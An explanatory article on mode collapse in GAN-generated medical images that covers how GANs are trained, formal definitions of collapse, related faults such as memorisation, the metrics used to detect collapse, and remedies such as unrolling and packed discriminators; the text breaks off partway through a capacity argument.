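# Mode collapse in GAN-generated medical images and the metrics used to detect it

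## How GANs make medical images and how the results are judged

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system in which two neural networks train against each other until one can produce new images resembling those in a training set. Medical researchers use GANs to make synthetic X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, mostly because real ones are scarce, private and expensive to label. The best-known fault of GANs is mode collapse, in which the images look right individually but together cover only part of the variety among real patients.

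A GAN can omit a common anatomical variation even if every image it produces is flawless. Brain angiograms, which are scans of the brain's blood vessels, provide an example. The posterior communicating arteries are two short vessels, one on each side, that connect the front and back of the circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain. Some people's scans show both vessels, some show one and some show neither. *Metrics that Matter* (Deo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested image metrics on a collection of angiograms in which these shares were roughly 40%, 40% and 20%. If a GAN trained on such scans produced flawless images with one or both arteries but never an image with neither, a radiologist could study any single image and find nothing wrong. The omission would become apparent only by counting how many images in the set show both, one or neither. A diagnostic tool trained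 only on these images would have no examples of scans with neither artery, which made up about a fifth of that collection.

### Two networks and one objective

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design. The generator takes a random vector, a list of numbers drawn from a simple distribution such as a bell curve, and turns it into an image. Different vectors should give different images. The discriminator takes a real or generated image and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the image came from the training data. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side improving because the other does.

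Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. In each round, the computer uses the generator to turn a small batch of random vectors into images and takes an equal batch of real scans. It then slightly adjusts the discriminator's weights (the network's internal numbers) to raise its output for the real scans and lower it for the generated images. Next, it draws new random vectors and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the discriminator's output for generated images. The generator never receives a real scan, only a signal passed back through the discriminator that indicates how each pixel would have to change to raise the output. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator steps per generator step but used one in their experiments because it required the least computation. Training the discriminator to its optimum in every round would take too much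 computation, and the discriminator would overfit on a finite dataset.

In symbols, the two networks play a minimax game:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real image, drawn from the distribution of real images $p_{\text{data}}$, and $z$ is a random vector drawn from the distribution $p_z$. The generator turns $z$ into the image $G(z)$, and $D(\cdot)$ is the discriminator's output. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many draws. Updates to the discriminator push $V$ up, and updates to the generator push it down. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for every real scan and 0.1 for every generated one, $V$ is $2\log 0.9$, or about −0.21, close to its upper limit of zero. If the discriminator cannot tell real scans from generated ones and outputs 0.5 for all of them, $V$ falls to $-\log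 4$, or about −1.39.

That lower number has a special place in the theory. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images. With this discriminator in place, $V$ equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$, a measure of difference that reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the generator's best result is a perfect match, in which every variant turns up at its true rate, the missing arteries included. But the proof that training gets there assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real training offers neither.

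The generator's training objective also differs from the formula in practice. Early in training, generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. At that point $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is almost flat, which leaves the generator with very little to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which is about a hundred times as steep when the discriminator's output is 0.01.

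Few medical studies still use the original 2014 networks unchanged. DCGAN builds both networks from convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in an image. WGAN replaces the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score used to estimate the Wasserstein distance (how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other). Chen (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Networks in Medical Imaging*, attributes smoother gradients to the Wasserstein loss. StyleGAN2 passes the random vector through a separate small network and feeds the result into every layer of the generator, so that coarse structure and fine texture can be controlled separately.

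### What goes in, and what the images are for

The GAN in the angiogram example is unconditional. Its only input is a random vector, and training alone determines the mix of anatomies it generates. In a class-conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label, such as "pneumonia", so the user can choose how many images of each class to generate. This would help with the missing arteries only if someone had labelled the variants beforehand. It gives no control over unlabelled differences, such as those between two makes of scanner.

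Image-to-image generation starts from an existing image instead. The input may be a scan of another type. The two dominant designs for this are Pix2Pix, which learns from matched pairs of images, and CycleGAN, which doesn't need matched pairs. In *Generative Models for Medical Image Creation and Translation*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers from 2018 to 2023 and counted 59 that turned MRI into CT, mainly for radiotherapy planning, which requires a CT scan to calculate the dose. The input may also be a mask, a map that marks which pixels belong to which organ or lesion. Since the mask determines the anatomy in the generated image, it also serves as that image's annotation.

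Masks matter because of segmentation, the task of outlining a structure in an image pixel by pixel. Clinicians have to draw the training examples by hand, often over dozens of slices per patient. The usual measure of success is the Dice score, which compares a predicted outline $A$ with a true outline $B$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If a program marks 100 pixels as tumour, the true tumour has 120, and 90 pixels are in both, the score is (2 × 90)/(100 + 120), or 0.82.

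The most obvious use of synthetic images is as extra training data for segmentation and diagnosis, and the gains so far look modest. In *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 studies that had measured the effect. Compared with training on real images alone, adding synthetic images raised classification accuracy by a median of 4.3% and the Dice score by a median of 1.2%. Training only on synthetic images lowered the Dice score by a median of 10.2%. The reviewers judged only 60 of the studies to have a low risk of bias, so even the small gains deserve some caution.

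Synthetic images could also be shared when a hospital cannot release patient scans. The hospital might instead share the trained generator, which *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* (Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2025) calls "a model as a dataset". Either approach protects patients only if the generator has not memorised their scans. The risk is clear for heart scans, because they carry each person's individual anatomy, as *Synthetic Cardiac MRI Image Generation using Deep Generative Models* (Kumarasinghe, Devindio and colleagues, 2026) points out.

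Balancing rare classes is the use of GANs most exposed to mode collapse. Chen gives the example of a program that must distinguish benign cysts from malignant tumours in liver CT scans, with thousands of cysts to learn from but only a handful of tumours. A class-conditional GAN could generate more tumour images, but if it has collapsed, it may generate nearly the same tumour a thousand times. The classes would then look balanced, but the program would have learned little about how liver tumours vary.

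### Judging a set of images

Most generated medical images are small, typically around 256 × 256 pixels in the studies that Folguera-Profitós and colleagues reviewed. A greyscale image of that size is a list of 65,536 brightness values, and nearly all such lists look like static. Scans of real patients make up a tiny fraction of the possible images, and some kinds of scan are more common than others. Statisticians call this pattern a distribution and treat each scan as a draw from it. A generator also has a distribution, because it turns random vectors into different kinds of image at certain rates. Evaluation aims to measure how closely the two distributions match. Nobody can write down either one, so researchers compare a sample of hundreds or thousands of generated images with a reference set of real ones.

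Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because shifting a scan two pixels to the left changes thousands of values while the anatomy stays the same. Most metrics therefore begin with a feature extractor, a trained network (or a set of fixed formulas) that turns each image into a shorter list of numbers called features. Images with similar features count as similar. The usual extractor is Inception-v3, a network trained to classify everyday photographs. The software drops its last layer, which names the object, and keeps the 2,048 numbers that feed into it. If those numbers barely change when a small artery disappears, no metric computed from them can reveal that the variant with that artery is missing from the generated images. Khosravi and colleagues note that medical imaging has no universally accepted extractor.

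A good score can mean different things, whichever features are used to compute it. Fidelity is how closely individual generated images resemble real ones, and diversity is how much the generated images differ from one another. A GAN that produced the same perfect angiogram a thousand times would have excellent fidelity but no diversity, and one that produced static would have the reverse. A GAN with both can still miss an anatomical variant. Its images with one or two communicating arteries can vary a great deal, for example in the width and course of the other vessels, while the third variant is absent. Detecting that requires a measure of coverage, which is how much of the variety in real images the generated set includes. A generator that simply reproduced its training scans could do well on all three measures, so memorisation needs a separate check.

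Published studies seldom evaluate generated images in so many ways. The review by Folguera-Profitós and colleagues covered 160 studies, all of which reported some downstream result because the review required one. Of these, 101 reported an automated image-quality metric, 50 used human readers, and 47 did neither. The human readers most often took a visual Turing test, in which experts try to tell generated images from real ones. Studies with automated metrics most commonly used only one, usually the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares summary statistics of the features of real and generated images and is lower when those statistics are closer.

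In a smaller survey of 28 papers, Deo and colleagues found that the most common metrics compare an image with a particular original. These metrics suit tasks such as sharpening a blurred scan, where an original exists. Some researchers also apply them to images generated from random vectors, by pairing each generated image with the most similar real one. A collapsed generator can score very well this way, because every image it makes may closely match a real one, and the real images left unpaired are not counted.

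### GANs beside diffusion models

Diffusion models are now used alongside GANs to generate medical images. During training, a diffusion model receives real images with varying amounts of added noise and learns to remove it. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many small steps. Khosravi and colleagues describe choosing a type of generator as a trade-off among image quality, coverage of the variety in real images, and speed. GANs make good images quickly but may miss some of that variety, while diffusion models do well on quality and coverage but are slower.

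GANs hold a larger share of the accumulated evidence than diffusion models, but new work is moving to diffusion. In the review by Folguera-Profitós and colleagues, which covers peer-reviewed work from January 2020 to September 2025, 119 of the 160 studies used GANs and 28 used diffusion models. Waheed, Noor and Ashraf (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Synthetic Medical Images Generation*, found a much narrower gap among 120 papers from 2021 to 2026, with 36% using GANs and 26% using diffusion models. Another review, *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, calls diffusion "the new mainstream for medical image synthesis". These accounts can be reconciled, because a count over five or six years includes many papers from before diffusion models had spread, and admitting only peer-reviewed work further delays the inclusion of the newest methods. Image-to-image translation may be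 an exception to the move towards diffusion, since Pang and colleagues found GANs still dominant there, although the literature they reviewed stops in 2023.

The reviews mostly favour diffusion models on image quality. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) describes diffusion as typically outperforming GANs, with steadier training and better coverage. Deo and colleagues also found an advantage for diffusion when they ran segmentation programs on images from ready-made generators. They estimated a Dice score of 0.91 for brain vessels in the diffusion model's images, against 0.67 for the GAN's. For brain tumours the figures were 0.78 and 0.56. Another network had to predict these scores because generated images have no true outline to compare with, and the test involved only one GAN and one diffusion model per dataset. The results are decent evidence about those particular models but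 weak evidence about coverage, because a segmentation program can do well on every image in a set that lacks a whole variant.

Some newer systems also use adversarial training. Many medical diffusion models are latent diffusion models, which work on a version of the image compressed by a separate network, an autoencoder. In the pipelines in *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues, 2026), this autoencoder is still trained partly with an adversarial loss. Rare anatomy also remains difficult for diffusion models. In *Shape-guided Conditional Latent Diffusion Models for Synthesising Brain Vasculature*, Deo (2023) used a diffusion model to generate three classes of the circle of Willis. Two classes had FIDs of 4.41 and 3.88, while the class with few training examples had a worse FID of 7.63. FID tends to be higher when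 it is calculated from fewer images, so part of that gap may come from the metric, but the generated vessels of that class also looked less accurate.

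## What counts as mode collapse and what does not

A mode is a distinct region of the distribution of real patients' scans, such as scans showing one anatomical variant or disease, or scans from one type of scanner. Mode collapse occurs when a generator never produces images from some mode, produces them far too rarely, or produces them with too little variety. All three are judged against the real scans, so a thousand similar images are a fault only if a thousand real scans would have differed more.

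Some researchers instead define collapse by how the generator maps inputs to images. *A Survey on Training Challenges in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Saad, O'Reilly and Rehmani, 2022) describes it as a generator returning similar images for different inputs. *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes distant random vectors producing the same or similar images. Collapse usually looks like this, but the description also fits generators that have not collapsed. If 40% of patients had nearly identical anatomy, a perfect generator would turn 40% of its random vectors into nearly identical images.

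### An exact definition

Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, observed that the field had no agreed definition of mode collapse and proposed one. Let $P$ be the distribution of real images and $Q$ the distribution of generated images. For any set $S$ of possible images, $P(S)$ is the share of real images that fall in $S$, and $Q(S)$ is the share of generated images that do. The generator shows $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-mode collapse if there is a set $S$ for which

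$$P(S) \ge \delta \quad \text{and} \quad Q(S) \le \varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le \varepsilon < \delta \le 1$$

The collapse is more severe when $\delta$ is large and $\varepsilon$ is small. In the angiogram example, let $S$ be all scans with neither posterior communicating artery, which made up 20% of the real collection. A GAN that never makes such a scan shows (0, 0.2)-collapse, and one that makes them 2% of the time shows (0.02, 0.2)-collapse. A GAN could also make them the correct 20% of the time, but with nearly the same vessels in every image. Then $S$ is every scan of that variant except the ones resembling the repeated image. This set still contains almost 20% of real scans and almost no generated ones, so the same inequality also covers lost variety within a mode.

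Lin and colleagues used a toy example to show why a single distance between $P$ and $Q$ is not enough. The real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One generator produces nothing below 0.2 and spreads its output evenly over the rest. Another covers the whole range but produces values in the lower half at 0.6 times the correct rate and values in the upper half at 1.4 times the correct rate. The total variation distance from the real data, which is the largest gap between $P(S)$ and $Q(S)$ over all sets $S$, is 0.2 for both generators. But the first generator misses a fifth of the data, while the second still puts 12% of its output there.

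Any mismatch between the distributions of real and generated images leaves some set of images under-represented, so every imperfect generator has collapsed to some degree. Researchers therefore have to choose how much under-representation counts as mode collapse, and in practice they choose loosely.

### Between classes and within them

Inter-class collapse is the loss of whole classes, and intra-class collapse is the loss of variety within a class that the generator still produces. *Report on the AAPM Grand Challenge on deep generative modeling* (Deshpande, Kelkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 medical imaging contest that provided examples of both. Entrants trained generators on about 108,000 slices through simulated breasts of four types, which differ in how much fat and glandular tissue they contain. Fatty and dense breasts each made up 10% of the training images, and the two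 intermediate types 40% each. The organisers did not give entrants the type labels, and they used a classifier to sort 10,000 images from each generator by type.

Two of the nine ranked entries, one a GAN and the other a diffusion model, generated images of dense breasts only about 4% of the time. Deshpande and colleagues called this mode collapse, but they did not apply the term to a third entry, in which fatty breasts made up 3% of the images.

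One of the two runners-up, a GAN, matched the four class shares exactly. Its developers had sorted the training images into four clusters and trained a class-conditional GAN on them, which let them set the mix of classes directly. But its coverage score for the fatty class was 0.0, where about 1 is ideal. Coverage is low when few real images have a generated image nearby. Its density score, which is high when generated images land among real ones, was 1.0. Most likely, the GAN made believable fatty breasts from one small part of the real range, which is intra-class collapse. The other runner-up also matched the class shares but scored 0.0 on both measures for fatty breasts. Its images apparently lay away from the real ones altogether, so its main fault was poor fidelity. Deshpande and colleagues calculated these scores from only two summary numbers per image, so they are a weak test of finer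 differences.

Variety can also disappear from one part of the anatomy. In two entries, the ligaments (strands of connective tissue) stayed almost the same from image to image. Counting breast types or looking for duplicate images would not reveal this, because the other tissues can still vary. Saad and colleagues give an intra-class example that is easier to see, in which a GAN for chest X-rays repeatedly produced similar lungs.

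### Faults that resemble collapse

Memorisation is the reproduction of training images or near-copies of them, whereas collapse is the loss of some kinds of image from the generated set. Deo and colleagues simulated the two separately. For collapse, they removed the scans with neither communicating artery, and then also skewed the remaining two variants to a ratio of 1:5. For memorisation, they replaced between 5% and 45% of a set with training images or, in a separate test, with duplicates of images already in the set. The duplicates fit better under collapse, because a set that repeats its own images has lost variety, whether or not those images came from the training data.

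Mode invention is the production of images with features that no patient has. Deo and colleagues imitated it by brightening the grey matter and darkening the white matter in brain MRI scans until the contrast was physically implausible. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, separated invention from collapse by splitting each distribution in two:

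$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\nu_Q$$

Here $\mu$ is a part that the real and generated distributions share, $\nu_P$ is the real variety that the generator misses, and $\nu_Q$ is the spurious part of its output. If a GAN makes angiograms with one or both arteries in equal numbers but never makes one with neither, $\alpha$ can be 1 and $\beta$ 0.8, because all its images show real anatomy but a fifth of the real anatomy is missing. If a generator adds spurious images but misses no real variety, $\beta$ can be 1 while $\alpha$ is below 1.

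The same generator can merge classes and fail to reproduce a rare one. Kelkar, Gotsis and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the ability of generative adversarial networks*, trained StyleGAN2 on an even mixture of two simulated ultrasound textures. It produced too many images with values between the two, partly merging the classes. When one texture made up only 5% of the training images, StyleGAN2 failed to reproduce that texture.

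Blur is a loss of fine detail, and it can affect every mode equally. Sajjadi and colleagues compared two GANs trained on handwritten digits. One produced realistic digits but left some out, while the other appeared to cover all ten but produced poor images of them. Their FIDs were similar, at 32 and 29. They also confirmed that variational autoencoders, older generators that compress and reconstruct images, tend to make blurrier images than GANs but cover more of the real variety. Blur and collapse are harder to separate in medical images. If blur erases every thin communicating artery, scans that should show one show none, and the mix of variants changes.

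Model collapse has a similar name but develops over several generations of models, when developers train each new model on the output of the previous one. Rare cases tend to disappear early, and later models can lose most of their variety. Mode collapse, by contrast, can occur in a single GAN trained only on real scans. If a hospital then trained a second GAN on the first one's images, the missing anatomy would stay missing and more could disappear. Keeping the real scans in the training set at each step can prevent much of this loss.

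### Four hard cases

Suppose a generator replays all 500 of its training images, each equally often. Under the definition by Lin and colleagues, this is the worst collapse possible. Let $S$ be every possible image except those 500. Practically every scan of a new patient falls in $S$ and no generated image does, so $P(S)$ is close to 1 and $Q(S)$ is 0. But a radiologist who sorted the output by anatomy would find every variant in the training set, at its training rate, and so would see no collapse. The radiologist's answer is more useful. This generator has memorised its data, and calling it collapsed would hide the fact that its output is as varied as 500 real patients. If it replayed only the scans with both arteries, it would have memorised and collapsed.

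A generator that makes every disease, but only as one scanner would show it, has collapsed. Deo and colleagues classify such cases separately, as "density shift", and simulated them by changing the mix of two Philips scanners from 50:50 to as much as 90:10. If half the real scans come from one of those scanners but only a tenth of the generated ones do, that is (0.1, 0.5)-collapse. Whether it is inter-class or intra-class depends on whether the classes are scanners or diseases. Kelkar and colleagues observed a nearly complete collapse of this kind when they trained StyleGAN2 on 100,000 simulated mammogram textures, half of them blurred to imitate a second hospital with lower-resolution equipment. The generated images looked realistic, but they entirely missed the values of two texture measures, coarseness and complexity, that were typical of the blurred half.

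A class-conditional GAN that generates only one distinct image per label shows total intra-class collapse. Label counts can't reveal this, because the user sets them. The average difference between images across the whole set could also still be fairly high, since the one pneumonia image may differ a good deal from the one healthy image. Detecting the collapse requires comparing real and generated images with the same label.

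The last case is a generator that faithfully copies the distribution of a training set in which a disease is absent. The generator has done what the GAN objective rewards and has not collapsed relative to that training set, but its images lack a mode found among the patients a hospital will see. It makes sense to call this a gap in the data, because collecting more scans would fix it and changing the GAN's training would not. Such gaps are common in small datasets. If a variant occurs in one patient in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that a random sample of 500 patients includes nobody with it.

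A gap of this kind can do more damage in image-to-image generation. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, trained CycleGANs on simulated scans to convert one type of brain MRI scan into another. Half the input scans showed tumours, but the share of target images with tumours varied from 0% to 100%. When the targets were all healthy, CycleGAN removed tumours from the scans of patients who had them. When the targets all had tumours, it added them to scans of healthy brains. The classifier used to count tumours was only 80% accurate, but the changes are also plain to see in the example images. An added tumour is not mode invention, because other patients do have such tumours. It is false only for that patient, so detecting it would require comparing each output with its input rather than comparing the two sets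 of images as wholes.

### Whether anatomy has modes

A serious objection to all of this is that the number of missing modes depends on who draws the categories. Unlike digits, which come in ten kinds, anatomy is mostly continuous. A communicating artery can have almost any width, and whether a very thin one counts as absent depends on the scanner and the person reading the scan. Breast density has four official categories, but a committee could have chosen three or six. Using the statistical definition of a mode, a peak in a distribution, doesn't solve the problem, because heart size might have only one peak. A GAN that made only average hearts would cover that peak while omitting every enlarged heart.

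Lin and colleagues accepted that there is no standard way to divide a distribution into modes, so their definition allows any set $S$. As the 500 replayed images show, with no limit on $S$, a contrived set can make almost any finite collection look collapsed. The definition becomes testable when someone fixes the sets in advance.

One way to check for mode collapse is to sort real and generated images into stated clinical categories and compare the shares. Deo and colleagues did this with the communicating arteries, and Deshpande and colleagues with breast types. The category boundaries may be arbitrary, but they are the same for both sets of images, so a large difference in shares is still meaningful. However, this test can only detect differences in the categories someone chose. A classifier that must choose among four breast types will also assign a malformed breast to one of them.

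The alternative is to define regions in a feature space. Sajjadi and colleagues grouped real and generated images into 20 clusters by their Inception features and compared the number of each in every cluster. Wu and colleagues, who worked with faces and vehicles, objected that classes are sometimes impossible to define or list. They used features from a network trained to recognise individuals and measured how often a generator produced images close to a given one. Neither method requires labels, but each still involves an arbitrary choice, now of the features, the number of clusters or the distance that counts as close. Wu and colleagues' method also uses no real images, so it can find where generated images are concentrated but can't show that a real variant is missing.

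So the objection is right that anatomy has no true number of modes, and saying only that a GAN is "free of mode collapse" means very little. A metric can test a more specific claim, such as that the GAN generates scans with neither communicating artery about as often as they occur in a named reference set, but the number of images limits what the test can show. No sample can prove that a probability is exactly zero. If 10,000 generated scans include none with a particular variant, its true rate could still be about 0.03%, though that hardly matters when the real rate is 20%. The size of the reference set is usually the tighter limit. A random sample of 100 real scans has a 37% chance of containing no example of a variant found in 1% of patients, in which case a metric that uses those scans as its reference can't show that the generator has lost the variant.

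## Why adversarial training loses diversity

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that a GAN should not collapse under ideal conditions, but real training falls short of those conditions. Researchers have attributed collapse to the generator's objective, the alternating training of the two networks, and various limits of the discriminator. More than one of these proposed causes may affect the same GAN, and each has led to its own remedies.

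### An objective that barely penalises missing modes

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and the answer depends on which of the two comes first. With $P$ for the real distribution and $Q$ for the generated one,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

This sum weights each kind of image by how often the generator makes it, so a kind it never makes adds nothing. In $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, the weights are the rates among real patients, and a kind missing from the generator's output adds an infinite amount.

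Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out which of these a GAN follows. They assumed an optimal discriminator and the usual generator loss, in which the generator maximises $\log D(G(z))$. Each update then moves the generator in the direction that most reduces

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

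Suppose one anatomical variant makes up 5% of real scans, and the generator never produces it but produces everything else in the right proportions. Every other kind of image is then 1/0.95 times as common as it should be, so $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is −ln 0.95, or about 0.051 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Subtracting twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, about 0.035, leaves a net penalty of only about 0.016. Under $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, the penalty for the same omission would be infinite. If instead 5% of the generated images showed anatomy that no patient has, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ would be infinite, and so would the net penalty, because the subtracted term never exceeds 2 ln 2.

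This objective equals $2\,\mathrm{KL}(\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)\,\|\,P)$, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the real and generated distributions match, so a generator at that minimum would still cover every variant. During training, however, the objective penalizes the loss of a rare variant far less than it penalizes unrealistic images.

These figures assume that the two distributions overlap, which Arjovsky and Bottou gave reasons to doubt. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers can reach only a thin, 100-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images. Real scans probably lie on a thin surface too, and two such surfaces hardly ever coincide. When they don't, both KL divergences are infinite and the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of ln 2, whether or not a variant is missing. To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN for up to 25 passes through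 its data, froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. It separated real from generated images perfectly, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates.

Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) raises a stronger objection to blaming the divergence. GANs trained to minimise an approximation of $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, which should heavily penalise missing modes, still produce only a few. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ also favours dropping modes only when the generator is too simple to represent them all. A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks will cover one peak under $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ and straddle both under $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, but a generator that can produce both peaks scores best on either measure by doing so. Because GANs often produce fewer modes than their capacity allows, Goodfellow concluded that the training procedure was at fault. The objective can explain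 why a lost variant is slow to return, but not why it was lost, so changing the divergence alone does little to fix the problem.

### Taking turns

The goal of GAN training, $\min_G \max_D$ in the notation of the first section, is a generator that does well against the best discriminator for that generator. In practice, each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed. The best generator against a fixed discriminator produces the same image for every random input, namely the image with the highest score. Alternating updates can therefore behave like $\max_D \min_G$, where the generator is optimized last and the discriminator does not change in response.

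Each update changes the generator's weights only slightly, so the generator does not jump at once to the image the discriminator scores highest. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes each update as a partial collapse towards that image. The discriminator then learns to reject images of that kind, a different kind scores highest, and the generator's output shifts towards it.

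"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" demonstrates mode collapse with points on a plane instead of images. The real points formed eight tight clusters arranged in a ring. An ordinary GAN's output moved around the ring, mostly in one cluster at a time, and training never settled. If the eight clusters were eight anatomical variants, the variants in the final images would depend on when someone stopped the training.

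Metz and colleagues' remedy, unrolling, makes each generator update take account of the discriminator's likely response. Before the update, the computer works out how the discriminator's weights $\theta_D$ would change over the next $K$ steps, and it evaluates the loss $f$ with the resulting weights $\theta_D^K$. The gradient for the generator's weights $\theta_G$ then has two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}f_K}{\mathrm{d}\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{\mathrm{d}\theta_D^K}{\mathrm{d}\theta_G}$$

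Ordinary training uses only the first part. The second part measures how a change in the generator would alter the future discriminator, and so how much of the gain from producing only one image would soon disappear. Updating the discriminator more times between generator updates does not supply this second part. With ten steps of unrolling, the GAN's output spread quickly to all eight clusters and stayed there.

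Unrolling also helped with small photographs. Metz and colleagues searched for the closest match each generator could make to each of a set of training photographs. The generator trained with ten unrolling steps came closest for 61% of them, and the one trained with none for under 1%. The generated photographs showed no obvious difference in quality, so a person looking through them would not have known which generator had lost more diversity.

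The evidence that unrolling helps is weaker for GANs of ordinary size. For a harder test, Metz and colleagues stacked three handwritten digits in an image's three colour channels, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 modes. Reasonably large GANs covered all 1,000 without unrolling, so the researchers switched to smaller ones. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, ten steps of unrolling raised the number of modes about tenfold. When it was half the generator's size, ten steps raised the number by 30% and one step did not raise it. The computation for each update grows in proportion to the number of steps. Goodfellow estimates in his tutorial that fully optimising the discriminator takes tens of thousands of steps, so ten is a very rough approximation.

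Cycling also can't explain every collapse. Metz and colleagues noted that GANs normally leave out part of the distribution even after training has converged. For example, cycling can't explain why a medical GAN whose output has been stable for days never generates one anatomical variant.

### Scoring one image at a time

An ordinary discriminator scores each image separately. If a generator makes the same convincing angiogram a hundred times in one batch, each copy gets the score it would get alone, and nothing in the signal passed back to the generator pushes the copies apart. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) says that the outputs "race toward a single point".

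Repetition does lower a repeated image's score over many batches, because the image appears more often among generated images than among real ones, but the effect can be slight. In the angiogram example, the GAN omits the 20% of scans with neither communicating artery and makes the other two variants 1.25 times as often as they occur in real scans. The optimal discriminator would give those two variants a score of 1/(1 + 1.25), or 0.44, compared with 0.5 if their frequencies matched. If the missing variant made up only 5% of real scans, the score for the remaining variants would be 0.49. With batches of a few dozen images, random variation could easily hide such a difference.

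Salimans and colleagues proposed minibatch discrimination, which lets the discriminator compare each image with the rest of its batch. An extra layer calculates how similar the image's features are to those of every other image in the batch, adds up the similarities and passes the totals on with the image's own features. The layer processes real and generated batches separately. The discriminator still classifies one image at a time, but it can learn that unusually high similarity is a sign of a generated image.

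Lin and colleagues proposed a simpler change in PacGAN. Their discriminator receives a pack of $m$ images, all real or all generated, and gives the whole pack one score. Only its input layer has to be larger. Packing makes a missing mode much easier to detect. If 20% of real angiograms show neither artery, 59% of real packs of four (1 − 0.8⁴) would contain at least one such scan, while the collapsed GAN's packs would never contain one.

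Packing also separates two kinds of error that are equally large when images are judged one at a time. In Lin and colleagues' toy example, the generator with a gap and the one with a milder imbalance both had a total variation distance of 0.2 from the real data. In packs of two, the distance grows to 0.36 for the generator with the gap and only 0.24 for the other, and in packs of four it grows to 0.59 and 0.34. A packed discriminator therefore penalises a gap more than a mild imbalance, which an ordinary discriminator does not.

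Lin and colleagues tested packing on the 1,000 digit combinations, using the same small networks as Metz and colleagues. The table shows the average number of modes covered.

| Training method | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Discriminator half the generator's size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN, run by Metz and colleagues | 31 | 628 |
| Ordinary GAN, run by Lin and colleagues | 79 | 488 |
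| Unrolling, 10 steps | 327 | 817 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 264 | 837 |
| Packs of two | 485 | 841 |
| Packs of four | 667 | 820 |

Packing did best with the smaller discriminator, and with the larger one the remedies were about equal. The comparison is loose because Lin and colleagues copied the unrolling results from Metz and colleagues and reported training their own networks five times as long. Minibatch discrimination gave inconsistent results. On a grid of 25 clusters it raised the average number covered from 17.3 to 23.8, but on a ring of eight it lowered the average from 6.3 to 4.3. In a version of the digits test with a different architecture, minibatch discrimination covered 25 modes and the ordinary GAN covered 79, while packing covered all 1,000 in every run.

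Rare conditions remain difficult even with packing. The 1,000 digit combinations are all equally common, and a mode counts as covered if it appears once in about 26,000 generated images. Clinical variants differ in frequency, and if one occurs in 1% of patients, only about 4% of real packs of four will include it, so the discriminator again has little evidence that the generator is missing it.

### Limited capacity

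Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a discriminator of limited size can accept a generator with a limited number of distinct outputs. Their argument begins with a generator that does nothing but replay $m$ images, drawn at random from the real distribution. For any one discriminator, the average score over a large enough sample is close to the average over all real images. A network with $p$ adjustable weights can take only so many meaningfully different forms, so a somewhat larger sample makes this true of every possible discriminator of that size at once. None of them can then separate the replayed images from the real distribution by more than a small margin $\varepsilon$. Apart from constants, the number of images required is

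$$m \approx \frac{p\,\log(p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

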